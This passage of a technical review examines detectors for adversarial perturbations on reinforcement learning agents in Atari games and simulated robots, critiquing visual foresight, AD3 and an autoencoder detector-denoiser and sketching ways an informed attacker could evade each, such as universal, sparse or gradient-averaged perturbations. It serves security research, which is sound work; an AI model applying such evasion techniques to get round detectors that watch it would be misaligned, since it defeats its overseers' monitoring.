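Among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, the closest to an agent's detector was one for speech recognition. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately and raised an alarm if the result differed from the beginning of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues optimised the full recording and three shorter versions of it towards the same false sentence. They fooled the recogniser and the detector every time, and evading the detector raised the median size of the largest change only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536. But unlike someone attacking a running agent, they could edit the whole recording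 before submitting it, and its second half did not depend on how the system had transcribed the first.

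## Detectors that check predicted frames and action sequences

A detector for image classifiers judges each image alone, but a detector for an agent can also use earlier frames and actions. Two detectors do this for Atari agents. Visual foresight, from 2017, predicts each frame from the preceding ones and compares the agent's response to the predicted frame with its response to the frame it received. The Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), from 2021, ignores the frames and checks whether the agent's actions follow one another as they do when there is no attack. The AD3 paper tests both detectors against attacks that the visual foresight paper did not try.

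### Comparing a frame with its prediction

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame from the last few frames and the agent's last few actions. At each step, the policy π processes both the received frame x and the predicted frame x̂, and the detector computes

D = ‖π(x̂) − π(x)‖₁

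D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If D exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

Suppose that, given the predicted frame in Pong, the agent chooses "up" with probability 0.7, "stay" with 0.2 and "down" with 0.1. An attacker alters the received frame so that the probabilities of "up" and "down" swap. D is then 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. A perturbation that doesn't change the agent's response gives a D near zero, even if the perturbation is easy to see.

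Visual foresight measures the change in the agent's response, which an attack needs in order to succeed, whereas the odds-ratio test for image classifiers relied on a side effect that an attacker could avoid. If the prediction is accurate, a large change in the response must increase D. The defence therefore depends on predictions staying accurate when the earlier frames are perturbed too. Lin, Liu and colleagues expected this because the attacker computes the perturbations to fool the agent, not the predictor.

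They tested the detector on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, they trained the predictor on a million frames of the agent's own play, with 30 percent of the actions chosen at random so that the data included unusual situations. The attacks were FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, all with ε = 0.003. The attacker had white-box access to the agent but did not know about the detector, so the attacks were non-adaptive.

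In the detection test, the attacker perturbed each frame with probability one half. Visual foresight outperformed three detectors borrowed from image classification, which judge each frame alone, in all five games. Lin, Liu and colleagues counted a perturbed frame as an attack only if it changed the agent's action. This is sensible because other perturbations do no immediate harm, but it also selects the cases in which D should be large.

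An agent that acted on the predicted frames kept much of its return even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps, whereas an agent that chose a random action after each alarm did not. In Pong, the detector worked better as the predictor became more accurate. Lin, Liu and colleagues considered the method suited to games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, where the next frame is predictable.

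They called defence against an informed attacker an open problem and described two strategies such an attacker might use. One is to start perturbing frames several steps early, so that the predictor works from corrupted input. They argued that perturbing more frames would make the attack easier to spot. But a frame altered to mislead the predictor need not change the agent's immediate response, and D measures only that response, so the extra frames could pass without an alarm.

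The other strategy is to make the predictor output a frame that fools the agent. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested neither strategy and knew of no predictor that could produce such a frame for another network. However, the predictor and the agent are both neural networks, so an attacker with white-box access to both can compute gradients through them together, as attackers of image detectors do.

### One perturbation for every frame

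Lin, Liu and colleagues also hoped that time pressure would protect physical robots, because strong attacks need many gradient steps per frame. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can do this computation in advance. It used universal perturbations, a technique from image classification in which the attacker computes a single pattern that works on most inputs. During the attack, the attacker only adds the stored pattern to each frame.

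To compute the pattern r, the attacker records one episode of the agent's play and copies the agent's network. The attacker keeps only the states where the agent's estimated values for the different actions vary more than average, since a wrong action is likely to matter most there. The attacker then searches for an r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε that changes the agent's preferred action in as many of these states as possible.

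It starts from r = 0 and goes through the states one at a time. If r already changes the action in a state, the search moves on. Otherwise, it adds approximately the smallest change that would work there. Let g be the gap in value between the preferred action and a competing one, and w the gradient of that gap. If the network were linear, the smallest change that closes the gap would have size g/‖w‖ and point against w:

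Δr = −(g / ‖w‖²) · w

For example, if g = 0.5 and w = (3, 4), then Δr is (−0.06, −0.08). Because the network is not linear, the search repeats the step until the action changes, and then trims r to the budget. The search stops when r changes the action in 95 percent of the states or when the number of passes reaches a limit.

The agents in these experiments receive four frames at a time. One version of the attack, UAP-S, uses a different pattern for each of the four positions, and another, UAP-O, uses the same pattern for all of them. A third attack, OSFW(U), applies FGSM once, to the gradient averaged over recorded states, rather than searching for a pattern.

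Tekgul and colleagues attacked nine agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. At a perturbation size of ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels in an 8-bit image, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop.

Adding a stored pattern took about 0.027 milliseconds. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, which leaves the attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame after subtracting the agent's computing time. Preparation for the DQN agent in Pong took 36 seconds with UAP-S and 138 seconds with UAP-O. An older attack, OSFW, computes a new pattern from the first frames of every episode. This took more than five seconds while the game continued, so the attacker missed 102 states on average.

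FGSM was fast enough, taking only 1.3 milliseconds in Pong, but it was ruled out because it computes a perturbation for all four frames after the last one arrives. By then the agent has stored the other three in memory, and a real attacker would need to rewrite that memory. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is already in each frame when the agent stores it.

On the simulated walking robot, one FGSM step took 0.31 milliseconds, so a 25-step attack would take nearly all of the 7.9 milliseconds available. Faster hardware would allow more steps. More importantly, an attacker could include the detector in the search for a universal perturbation, without adding any computation during the episode. Tekgul and colleagues did not do this, but their timing results suggest that a real-time limit gives a detector little protection against attackers who can compute perturbations in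 advance.

Later work applies universal perturbations to other kinds of agent. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) applies them to policies trained to imitate demonstrations, and computes them on a substitute model built with knowledge of the training method and architecture. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) computes one for remote surgery policies from their training data and weights. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, uses a universal perturbation as a baseline and notes that it does not vary over time. A detector that looks for perturbations that change between frames would therefore miss it.

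### Visual foresight against universal perturbations

Tekgul and colleagues built their own version of visual foresight for DQN agents in Pong and Freeway. They chose the alarm threshold that gave the best detection and recovery. For comparison, they tested agents that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations, with a training budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. The table gives the average return in Pong over ten episodes. Without an attack, all the agents scored 21.

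| Attack | No defence, ε = 0.01 | Visual foresight, ε = 0.01 | Visual foresight, ε = 0.05 | Hardened agent, ε = 0.01 | Hardened agent, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 21.0 | −20.6 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | −14.1 | 21.0 | −20.6 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |

Visual foresight fully protected the agent against FGSM, which its designers had tested, even at about 17 times the budget they used. It gave no protection against OSFW(U), a different kind of attack. None of these attacks was adaptive, because the attacker computed the patterns from the agent alone, without using the predictor, the score or the threshold. The results therefore don't measure how well visual foresight resists an informed attacker. An attacker who also used the predictor could presumably do at least as well.

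Tekgul and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the failure. A plausible explanation is that universal perturbations happen to have the same effect as the first strategy that Lin, Liu and colleagues described for an informed attacker. Every frame the predictor receives already contains the perturbation, and a predictor that copies the unchanging parts of a scene may copy the perturbation too. The agent's responses to the received and predicted frames would then agree because both are wrong. Replacing the latest frame with a prediction also leaves most of the perturbation in place, because the other three frames in the agent's input are received frames.

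It is impossible to tell from the returns whether the detector missed the attack or raised an alarm and then supplied a bad action. The returns also depend on the quality of the rebuilt predictor, and Tekgul and colleagues report neither its accuracy nor a separate detection rate. In Freeway, visual foresight did better at ε = 0.01, with returns of 20.9 to 25.8 under the three universal attacks, compared with 32 without an attack. But at ε = 0.05, the return under OSFW(U) was zero.

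The paper describes visual foresight as effective against UAP-S, although the agent's average return in Pong was only 0.7. A separate table shows that the agent lost no games under that attack, but a game won by reaching 21 points has a return of at least 1, so ten wins can't average 0.7. Either some games stopped before either player reached 21, or the two tables come from different sets of games. Either way, the agent had lost nearly all of its usual 21-point margin.

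Without a detector, the hardened agents kept their full return in Pong at ε = 0.01 but failed at ε = 0.02. With visual foresight, by contrast, the return under UAP-S was higher at ε = 0.05 than at 0.01. This may be because a larger perturbation is easier to detect, or because the predictor is less likely to reproduce it.

### Comparing the order of actions

Tekgul and colleagues' detector, AD3, relies on the relation between an agent's successive actions. For example, an agent moving its paddle up usually continues upward for a few steps. AD3 uses clean episodes to estimate the probability of each action given the previous one. During play, it keeps a running estimate of the same probabilities for the current episode and computes the KL divergence between the two estimates.

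Consider an agent with two actions, "left" and "right". In clean play, it repeats its last action 80 percent of the time and switches 20 percent of the time. Under attack, it repeats and switches equally often. It still goes left half the time in both cases, so a count of single actions would reveal nothing. But the divergence of attacked from clean behaviour, given the previous action, is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats

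A short clean episode also differs from the long-run probabilities by chance. In this example, the average divergence of a clean episode after n actions is about 1/n, or 0.017 after 60 actions and 0.0025 after 400. AD3 therefore ignores the start of each episode. In Pong, it skipped 400 steps and then required the divergence to stay high over a 200-step window.

Tekgul and colleagues used 12 clean episodes to learn the probabilities and another 24 to set the threshold. In Pong, the threshold was the highest divergence in those 24 episodes. Counting each episode as one case, they report the detector's precision, which is the share of alarms that were justified, and its recall, which is the true positive rate. They ran five attacks against three agents in each game, at ε = 0.01.

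The detector's precision and recall were perfect in all 15 combinations in Pong and in 12 in Freeway. In the other three Freeway combinations, it missed two in ten episodes with FGSM against the DQN agent and about half of the episodes with two of the attacks on the PPO agent. It did worse in Breakout, where it had a precision of 0.7 and full recall for four of the attacks on the DQN agent, and 0.2 on both measures for OSFW(U).

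Precision depends on the test's ratio of clean to attacked episodes. If there were equal numbers of each, a precision of 0.7 with full recall would mean about four false alarms in every ten clean episodes. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2023) call AD3 "not effective in Breakout" in their slides on the work and cite a high false positive rate for the DQN and PPO agents.

Short episodes are the cause. An attacked agent in Breakout can lose within 112 steps, so Tekgul and colleagues shortened the initial wait to 60 steps and the window to 40. Breakout also has four actions, so AD3 must estimate 12 independent probabilities, compared with two in the example above. By the same approximation, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.1 nats after 60 steps, nearly half of what the attack in the example caused.

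The perfect scores in Pong probably overstate how reliable the detector would be in use. Tekgul and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best combination of precision and recall for each agent, and they do not mention testing those settings on separate episodes. Choosing settings this way also requires examples of attacks, which the detector's basic design does not need. The recall in Pong is based on about 150 attacked episodes, but there is less evidence on false alarms. Even 30 clean episodes without an alarm would be compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 10 percent per episode.

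Another experiment compared how often the DQN agent lost at Pong with each defence. With AD3, the losing rate was zero under every attack, but Tekgul and colleagues counted a game as not lost whenever AD3 raised an alarm before the end, because the agent could then suspend play. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have had a losing rate of zero. With a wait of 400 steps and a window of 200, an alarm in Pong would come after about 600 actions, or 40 seconds of play. The paper does not report how many points the agent had lost by then.

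Suspending play may be acceptable in a game that can be forfeited without penalty, but it doesn't help an agent that has to finish its task.

### Attacking fewer steps

Tekgul and colleagues write in their abstract that AD3 "detects all known adversarial perturbations" against these policies, but they are more cautious in their limitations section. AD3 assumes that the attacker perturbs frames consistently throughout the episode, so an informed attacker could avoid detection by perturbing fewer frames, or by perturbing a few chosen states to lure the agent somewhere harmful. They tested neither attack, arguing that fewer perturbations would do less damage and leaving the luring attack to future work.

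In the example with two actions, if the attacker perturbs a random quarter of the steps, the agent repeats its last action 72.5 percent of the time, and the divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.016 nats. If the attacker perturbs a tenth of the steps, the divergence falls to 0.0027 nats, about the level that chance produces in 400 clean actions. When perturbations are rare, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of their frequency, so halving the number of perturbed steps cuts it to about a quarter.

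AD3 compares every value after the initial wait with the same threshold. The highest clean values are likely to come soon after the wait, when the estimates are still unstable. Chance affects the estimates less as actions accumulate, which would normally help the defender in a longer episode, but AD3 does not lower its threshold to match. An attacker who stays below the threshold could continue for the rest of the episode.

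Whether the damage falls as quickly as the signal depends on which steps the attacker chooses. Most actions in Pong hardly matter while the ball is far from the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to design a strategically timed attack, which perturbs a frame only when

maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s) ≥ β

The left side is large when the agent strongly prefers one action to another, and the threshold β sets how often the attacker attacks. In five Atari games, attacking an average of 25 percent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking every step. Lin, Hong and colleagues presented the lower frequency as a way to avoid detection but did not test it against a detector.

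The strategically timed attack is based only on the current decision. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds a prediction of the consequences. The attacker trains a model of the environment, simulates every short sequence of wrong actions from the current state, and attacks only if one of them would lead to a sufficiently dangerous state. In Pong, danger depends on the distance between the paddle and the ball and on the probability that the ball is about to reach the edge.

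Perturbing two steps was enough to make the agent miss the ball in Pong and Breakout, while the strategically timed attack needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout. Sun, Zhang and colleagues give the six steps in Pong as 9 percent of the total, so two would be about 3 percent. In a driving simulator, perturbing one step could cause a crash, while the strategically timed attack needed about 80 steps in an episode of 400. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) likewise reported that perturbing 1 percent of frames completely deceived a DQN agent in Breakout. Their attacker had black-box access to the agent and could see its action probabilities.

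These results show that attacking less often does not necessarily do less damage, though it is more likely to when the attacker strikes at random or on a fixed schedule. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and compared attacks on every frame, on half of the episode and on every nth frame. Frequent perturbations and early ones were especially harmful. These agents have a memory, so an early error can persist after the attack stops, which gives an attacker another reason to time attacks carefully.

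Sparse attacks can still be detected. Even a few pairs of consecutive actions that almost never occur in clean play can raise the divergence sharply, and attackers who always force the agent's least preferred action are likely to produce such pairs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues state no perturbation budget, so their two-step result does not show that two small perturbations would suffice. Visual foresight scores every frame separately, so attacking less often does not hide the perturbed frames.

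Tekgul and colleagues' own data also cast doubt on the trade-off. The team attributes AD3's missed attacks to a low share of changed actions, and notes that the return sometimes stayed high in these cases. But for the DQN agent in Freeway, FGSM reduced the average return from 34 to 0, and AD3 still missed two of the ten attacked episodes. An attack can therefore ruin an agent's performance while the agent's action sequence looks normal to AD3, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection.

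AD3 checks how often pairs of actions occur, but not whether an action suits the situation. An attacker who knows this could make the agent repeat the actions from a recorded clean game, so that the pairs occur as often as in clean play. In a new game the ball would be elsewhere, so the paddle would move in a normal pattern but at the wrong times. According to Tekgul and colleagues, Hussenot and colleagues had already computed a separate universal perturbation for each action to make an agent follow an attacker's policy. An attacker who prepared such a set in advance would only have to select one perturbation at each step. The attack would need reliable control over the agent's actions, and nobody appears to have tried it on AD3. Later attacks limit how far an agent's whole trajectory departs from normal.

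As of 2026, neither detector seems to have been tested against an informed attacker in published work. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its description of AD3 from the original paper. Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, but on defences that compress, smooth or add noise to the input. These defences recovered little of the lost performance. One of the attacks widens the gap between the state that the agent's model predicts and the state it infers from the received frame. An attacker would need to keep that gap small to evade a detector based on prediction.

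## A detector paired with a denoiser on simulated robots

Visual foresight and AD3 protect agents that play Atari games. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) worked with simulated robots instead. A walking robot may fall if it stops after an alarm, so they paired the detector with a denoiser, a second network that estimates the true observation and lets the robot keep moving. Their defence recovered much of the lost return in most tests against non-adaptive attacks. They also ran an adaptive attack, but because of flaws in its design, the results don't show whether an informed attacker could evade the detector.

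### How the detector and denoiser work

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an internal code and then reconstructs the input from the code. The detector and the denoiser are both variational autoencoders, which means that the first half of the network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve and draws the code z at random from it. Both also have recurrent layers, which carry information forward from earlier observations. Training the detector maximises

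E[log p(oₜ | zₜ, h)] − KL(q(zₜ | oₜ, h) ‖ prior)

where h is what the recurrent layers retain from earlier steps. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the distribution q of codes close to a reference distribution, which limits how much detail the code can carry about any single observation.

The anomaly score is the largest gap between the observation and its reconstruction in any one coordinate:

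D(o) = ‖o − det(o)‖∞

If the walker's observed knee angle is 0.40 but the reconstructed angle is 0.31, and all the other numbers match to within 0.02, the score is 0.09. When the score exceeds the threshold τ, the agent acts on the denoiser's output, den(o). Otherwise it acts on o. The agent's weights never change.

This kind of detector works only if it reconstructs abnormal observations badly. Training makes it accurate on normal data but doesn't constrain how it reconstructs other data, so it may reconstruct some harmful observations well, and an adaptive attacker has to find those.

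### Training without attacking the robot

Xiong and colleagues needed pairs of clean and perturbed observations to train the denoiser. Collecting them from a robot under attack would make it fall repeatedly, which is expensive with a physical machine. They therefore recorded the trained agent's observations while it ran undisturbed and computed the perturbations afterwards. The detector learns only from the clean recording, while the denoiser learns to output the clean version of each observation, whether its input is clean or perturbed.

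They could also add a penalty, adapted from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' work on hardened agents, for any difference between the agent's actions on clean and on perturbed observations after denoising. The penalty trains the denoiser to remove the errors that affect the agent most.

One weakness of the method is that it records observations only during normal movement. The denoiser is therefore never trained on perturbed observations from a robot that earlier attacks have caused to stumble, although it has to handle them in use.

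According to the appendix of their June 2022 preprint, they tuned the detector's threshold to miss almost no attacks, which requires examples of attacks.

### Four attacks on five robots

The tests used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simplest was Hopper, a single leg with 11 observed numbers and three torques, and the most complex was Humanoid, with 376 observed numbers and 17 torques. The others were Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot had two agents, one trained with the PPO algorithm and one with TD3. The PPO agent draws its actions at random from a distribution, while the TD3 agent always picks the same action for the same observation. The perturbation budget ε ranged from 0.075 for Hopper to 0.15 for the three largest robots.

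Xiong and colleagues used four attacks:

- The opposite attack looks for the perturbation that moves the agent's action as far as possible from its usual one.
- The Q-function attack minimises Q(o, π(ô)), the estimated value in the true situation o of the action that the agent picks after seeing the perturbed observation ô.
- The optimal attack uses a second network, trained by reinforcement learning to output perturbations that lower the return.
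- The enchanting attack plans a harmful sequence of actions, then looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take the first one. It plans again at every step.

Only the first two attacks supplied training data for the denoiser, because they can run on a recording, while the other two require a robot to act under attack. All four attacks perturb an observation only when the agent's estimate of its future return is below a threshold, for example because the robot is about to fall.

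The defence raised the return in all 40 combinations of robot, agent and attack (five robots, two agents each and four attacks), but by very different amounts. In the examples below, the attacker did not know about the defence, and the "No attack" column gives the agent's return without the defence.

| Agent and attack | No attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
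| Hopper-TD3, opposite | 3,607 | 390 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d-TD3, optimal | 4,719 | 187 | 4,772 |
| HalfCheetah-PPO, enchanting | 8,069 | 274 | 4,477 |
| Ant-PPO, opposite | 5,698 | −351 | 5,404 |
| Ant-PPO, Q-function | 5,698 | −157 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid-TD3, optimal | 5,531 | 585 | 5,130 |

The detector wrongly flagged between 1 and 5 percent of observations when there was no attack. At 5 percent, a clean episode of 1,000 steps contains about 50 false alarms. Each one only replaces a good observation with an estimate of it, whereas this many alarms would be intolerable if the robot stopped at every one. Without an attack, the defended agents kept between 91 and 100 percent of their usual return.

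The detector missed at most 2 percent of perturbed observations in 35 of the 40 combinations. Its highest miss rate was 8 percent, for the opposite attack on Humanoid-TD3.

A high detection rate did not guarantee a good return. For the Ant-PPO agent, the share of missed perturbations rounded to zero under both the opposite attack and the Q-function attack, and the denoiser's average error was almost the same, at 0.023 and 0.024. Yet the agent kept 95 percent of its return under the opposite attack and only 18 percent under the Q-function attack. The small errors left after denoising apparently did far more harm under the Q-function attack, a difference that the average error doesn't capture.

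Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with ATLA, the method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that trains an agent against a learned attacker. Their agents earned more reward than ATLA's in six of ten cases when averaged over the four attacks, and in five of ten under each agent's worst attack. However, the comparison favours the new defence, because the attacks on it ignored the detector and denoiser. An ATLA agent has no separate defensive components, so the attacks on it targeted the whole defence.

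### The adaptive attack

For the adaptive test, the attacker had access to the agent, the detector and the denoiser. Xiong and colleagues modified the opposite, Q-function and enchanting attacks by replacing the agent's response π(ô) with its response after denoising, π(den(ô)), and adding a term for the detector. For the optimal attack, they trained the attacking network with the defence in place.

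Compared with the non-adaptive attacks on the same defended agents, the adaptive attacks changed the return by anywhere from −28 percent for Ant-TD3 to +63 percent for Hopper-TD3, both under the opposite attack. Xiong and colleagues wrote that some returns rose because the attacker has to deal with random steps in the detector and denoiser, and because fooling the agent and the detector together is harder than fooling the agent alone.

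Both reasons may be correct, but an attacker who knows about a defence can always use the non-adaptive attack instead. A competent adaptive attack should therefore do at least as much damage, apart from chance variation between episodes. The adaptive attack tested here did less damage in 23 of the 40 combinations. The Hopper-TD3 agent's return rose from 2,219 under the non-adaptive attack to about 3,600 under the adaptive one, which matches its return without any attack. This is evidence that the search for perturbations failed, rather than that the defence is strong.

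The attack did work on Ant-TD3, where all four versions lowered the return by a further 14 to 28 percent. Under the Q-function attack, the agent's return fell to roughly 1,800, compared with 5,805 when undisturbed.

### What the detector term measures

In the main text, Xiong and colleagues write that the attacker should lower the gap between the observation and its reconstruction. This is the right goal for evasion, because the alarm depends on that gap. But in the formulas in the preprint's appendix, the attacker maximises a different quantity,

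‖det(ô) − o‖∞

which is the distance between the reconstruction of the perturbed observation ô and the clean observation o. By the triangle inequality, this distance can't exceed the gap that the detector measures plus the size of the perturbation:

‖det(ô) − o‖∞ ≤ ‖det(ô) − ô‖∞ + ‖ô − o‖∞ ≤ D(ô) + ε

Rearranging gives D(ô) ≥ ‖det(ô) − o‖∞ − ε. If the attacker pushes the distance above τ + ε, the detector's score must exceed τ, which triggers the alarm.

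For example, suppose a joint angle has a clean value of 0.30, the attack budget is 0.10 and the detection threshold is 0.05. The attacker changes the angle to 0.40. If the detector reconstructs it as 0.42, the gap between the altered angle and the reconstruction is 0.02, so there is no alarm. The distance in the appendix, from the clean value to the reconstruction, is 0.12. If the reconstruction is 0.60, the gap is 0.20 and the detector raises an alarm, but the distance is 0.30. An attacker who follows the printed formula would prefer the second result.

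A small distance doesn't indicate evasion either. If the detector reconstructs the clean angle of 0.30 perfectly, the distance is zero, but the gap is 0.10 and the alarm goes off. In this example, the attack escapes detection only when the distance is between 0.05 and 0.15. The printed objective therefore doesn't measure evasion. The experiments may have used a different formula, though, and an attack with the right one might still have failed.

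The conference version of the paper has the same main text, with no correction, and refers to the appendix without including it. The published results can't show which objective the experiments used, because for the adaptive test they include only changes in return, not how often the detector raised an alarm. The natural place to check is the defence's public code repository, which is listed on Xiong's GitHub profile.

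### Evading the detector or defeating the denoiser

The adaptive attack in the main text has another problem, which reversing the sign would not fix. The denoiser acts only after an alarm, so an attacker can either avoid the alarm and mislead the agent with ô itself, or set off the alarm and mislead the agent with den(ô). The adaptive attack tries to avoid the alarm while optimising the agent's response to den(ô). When it does avoid the alarm, the agent responds to ô, so the attack has been optimised for an input the agent never receives.

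The combination would suit *MagNet* (2017), an earlier defence for image classifiers that also pairs autoencoder detectors with a cleaning network. MagNet cleans the images that its detectors accept, so an attacker's image has to both pass the detectors and survive the cleaning. Against the robots' defence, an attacker only has to do one or the other.

The appendix's formula tends to trigger the detector, so it at least targets the network that would then be in use, and it may be a fair test of the denoiser. A fuller test would try both routes in every state, use the more harmful perturbation, and record whether the detector raised an alarm.

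The optimal attack avoids these problems if its training reward is only the loss of return, because the attacking network can then learn which route works. The attack changed the return by between −16 and +17 percent, and the return fell for only four of the ten agents. This is the paper's best evidence that the defence can withstand an informed attacker, but it is modest because the return rose for five agents, so the attacking network had learned less than it could have. An attacker could have started from the non-adaptive network and kept any improvements.

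### Averaging over the detector's randomness

Xiong and colleagues describe the random steps in their autoencoders as a "natural barrier" to attacks. Each time the detector processes an observation, it draws a new code z and produces a slightly different reconstruction. A gradient computed from one draw may therefore point in the wrong direction for the next.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the standard remedy, called expectation over transformation. The attacker works on the average loss over the random draws instead of the loss for a single draw. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

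∇ₓ E[L(x, z)] = E[∇ₓ L(x, z)] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(x, zₖ)

the attacker can process the same observation K times, compute a gradient each time, and step along the average.

Suppose the correct gradient for one joint angle is 1, and the random code adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A gradient from a single draw has the right sign 58 percent of the time, so PGD with 25 steps of 0.05ε would move the angle by an average of only 0.2ε in the right direction. If the attacker averages 100 draws at each step, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the sign is right 98 percent of the time. That is enough to use the whole budget, but it takes 2,500 gradient computations per observation instead of 25.

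The defence is equally vulnerable in both cases, but the first attacker would report that it is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that defences which inject noise into a network often appear robust mainly because their gradients are unreliable. They also warn that the usual checklist for this problem doesn't catch every case.

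*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes checking for noisy gradients as a requirement in the field for designers of random defences. The main text of Xiong and colleagues' paper names randomness as the first obstacle for the adaptive attacker but doesn't describe any averaging. Some of the rises in return may therefore come from noisy gradients.

A simple test would be to replace each random code with its mean and repeat the attack. If the attack then does much more damage, the randomness had been hiding the useful direction. The perturbations would still have to work on the random version, since the robot uses that one. Another test would be to increase K until the damage stops growing.

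*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) found that averaging made no difference against an image defence that adds random noise to its input. Randomness can also make evasion harder even when the attacker knows the average gradient exactly. The detector makes a new random draw for each observation, so an attacker who gets the average score just below the threshold will still set off the alarm on many draws. To avoid this, the attacker has to get the average further below the threshold. But an alarm here only causes the observation to be denoised, so an attacker can tolerate some alarms as long as the remaining perturbations do enough damage.

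### Attacks on other autoencoder detectors

Attackers have evaded autoencoder detectors in other settings. MagNet's designers considered a grey-box attacker, who knew the classifier but not the defence's weights. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained their own copies of MagNet's autoencoders and concluded that the defence did not withstand attack.

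Industrial control is closer to robotics, because the measurements arrive one after another while the system runs. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) used data from two water distribution systems. Like the robots' detector, the detectors in these systems flag measurements that a model reconstructs badly. A white-box attacker altered sensor readings step by step, checking each change against the detector. A black-box attacker recorded normal operation and trained a separate autoencoder to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. Both could hide anomalies in real time, and the second needed little computation after training. However, these attackers only had to make existing anomalies look normal, without also making an agent choose a particular action.

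*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two goals in an attack on agents that take images as input. The attack generates a false frame with a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model is conditioned on recent history so that the frame fits what came before. During generation, one gradient changes the frame to push the agent towards a harmful action, and another lowers the frame's reconstruction error in an autoencoder trained on clean frames. The second gradient moves the frame in the direction that Xiong and colleagues describe in their main text.

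The attack was tested in the Atari game Freeway on an agent with a diffusion-based denoiser. One version of the attack follows the game's true history, and the other follows the false history the agent has already seen. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN agent scores about 34 in this game.

| Attack | Return | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.45 |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 4.36 |
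| Diffusion, true history | 21.8 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion, false history | 10.6 | 1.05 |

The diffusion attacks did more damage than PGD and had lower reconstruction errors, so a harmful frame does not always produce a high error in an autoencoder. But these attacks had no fixed budget and could change the content of a scene. One removed pedestrians from the camera image in a driving simulator. The attacker in the robot experiments had to stay within ε, which may leave far fewer ways to both harm the agent and evade the detector.

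Strengthening the gradient towards harmful actions made the agent choose wrong actions more often, but it also raised the reconstruction error. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured that error with the same autoencoder that had guided the attack. A defender would normally have a different one, and an attacker without access to it would have to rely on it reconstructing the same false frames well.

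## A detector that measures the curvature of the policy's loss

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a detector for Atari agents that uses only the agent's own network, whereas the detector for simulated robots is a separate network that has to learn what normal observations look like. The Atari detector changes each observation slightly and measures how the agent's confidence in its preferred action responds, on the theory that attacked observations respond differently from clean ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen call it the first method for detecting attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, although visual foresight had appeared six years earlier.

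They also ran adaptive attacks and reported how often the detector caught them, which Xiong and colleagues did not do for the robots' detector. Under the strongest of these attacks, the detector still caught between 38 and 85 percent of perturbed observations, depending on the game, at a false positive rate of 1 percent per observation. How much protection this gives depends on how many observations an attacker has to perturb and whether the attacker can choose ones that the detector will miss.

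### Measuring curvature around an observation

The detector starts from a cost, which compares the agent's action probabilities with a target distribution τ:

J(s, τ) = −Σₐ τ(a) ln π(a|s)

Here s is the input the agent receives, clean or perturbed. The detector chooses τ so that it puts all its probability on the action the agent prefers for that input. The loss is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gives that action. If the agent chooses "up" with probability 0.88, the loss is 0.13. If the probability falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69.

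The agents in the experiments estimate a value Q for each action instead of a probability. A follow-up study, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), converts such values into probabilities by making π(a|s) proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/T), where the temperature T sets how strongly the best action dominates.

The first-order test adds a little random noise n to the input and measures the change in cost:

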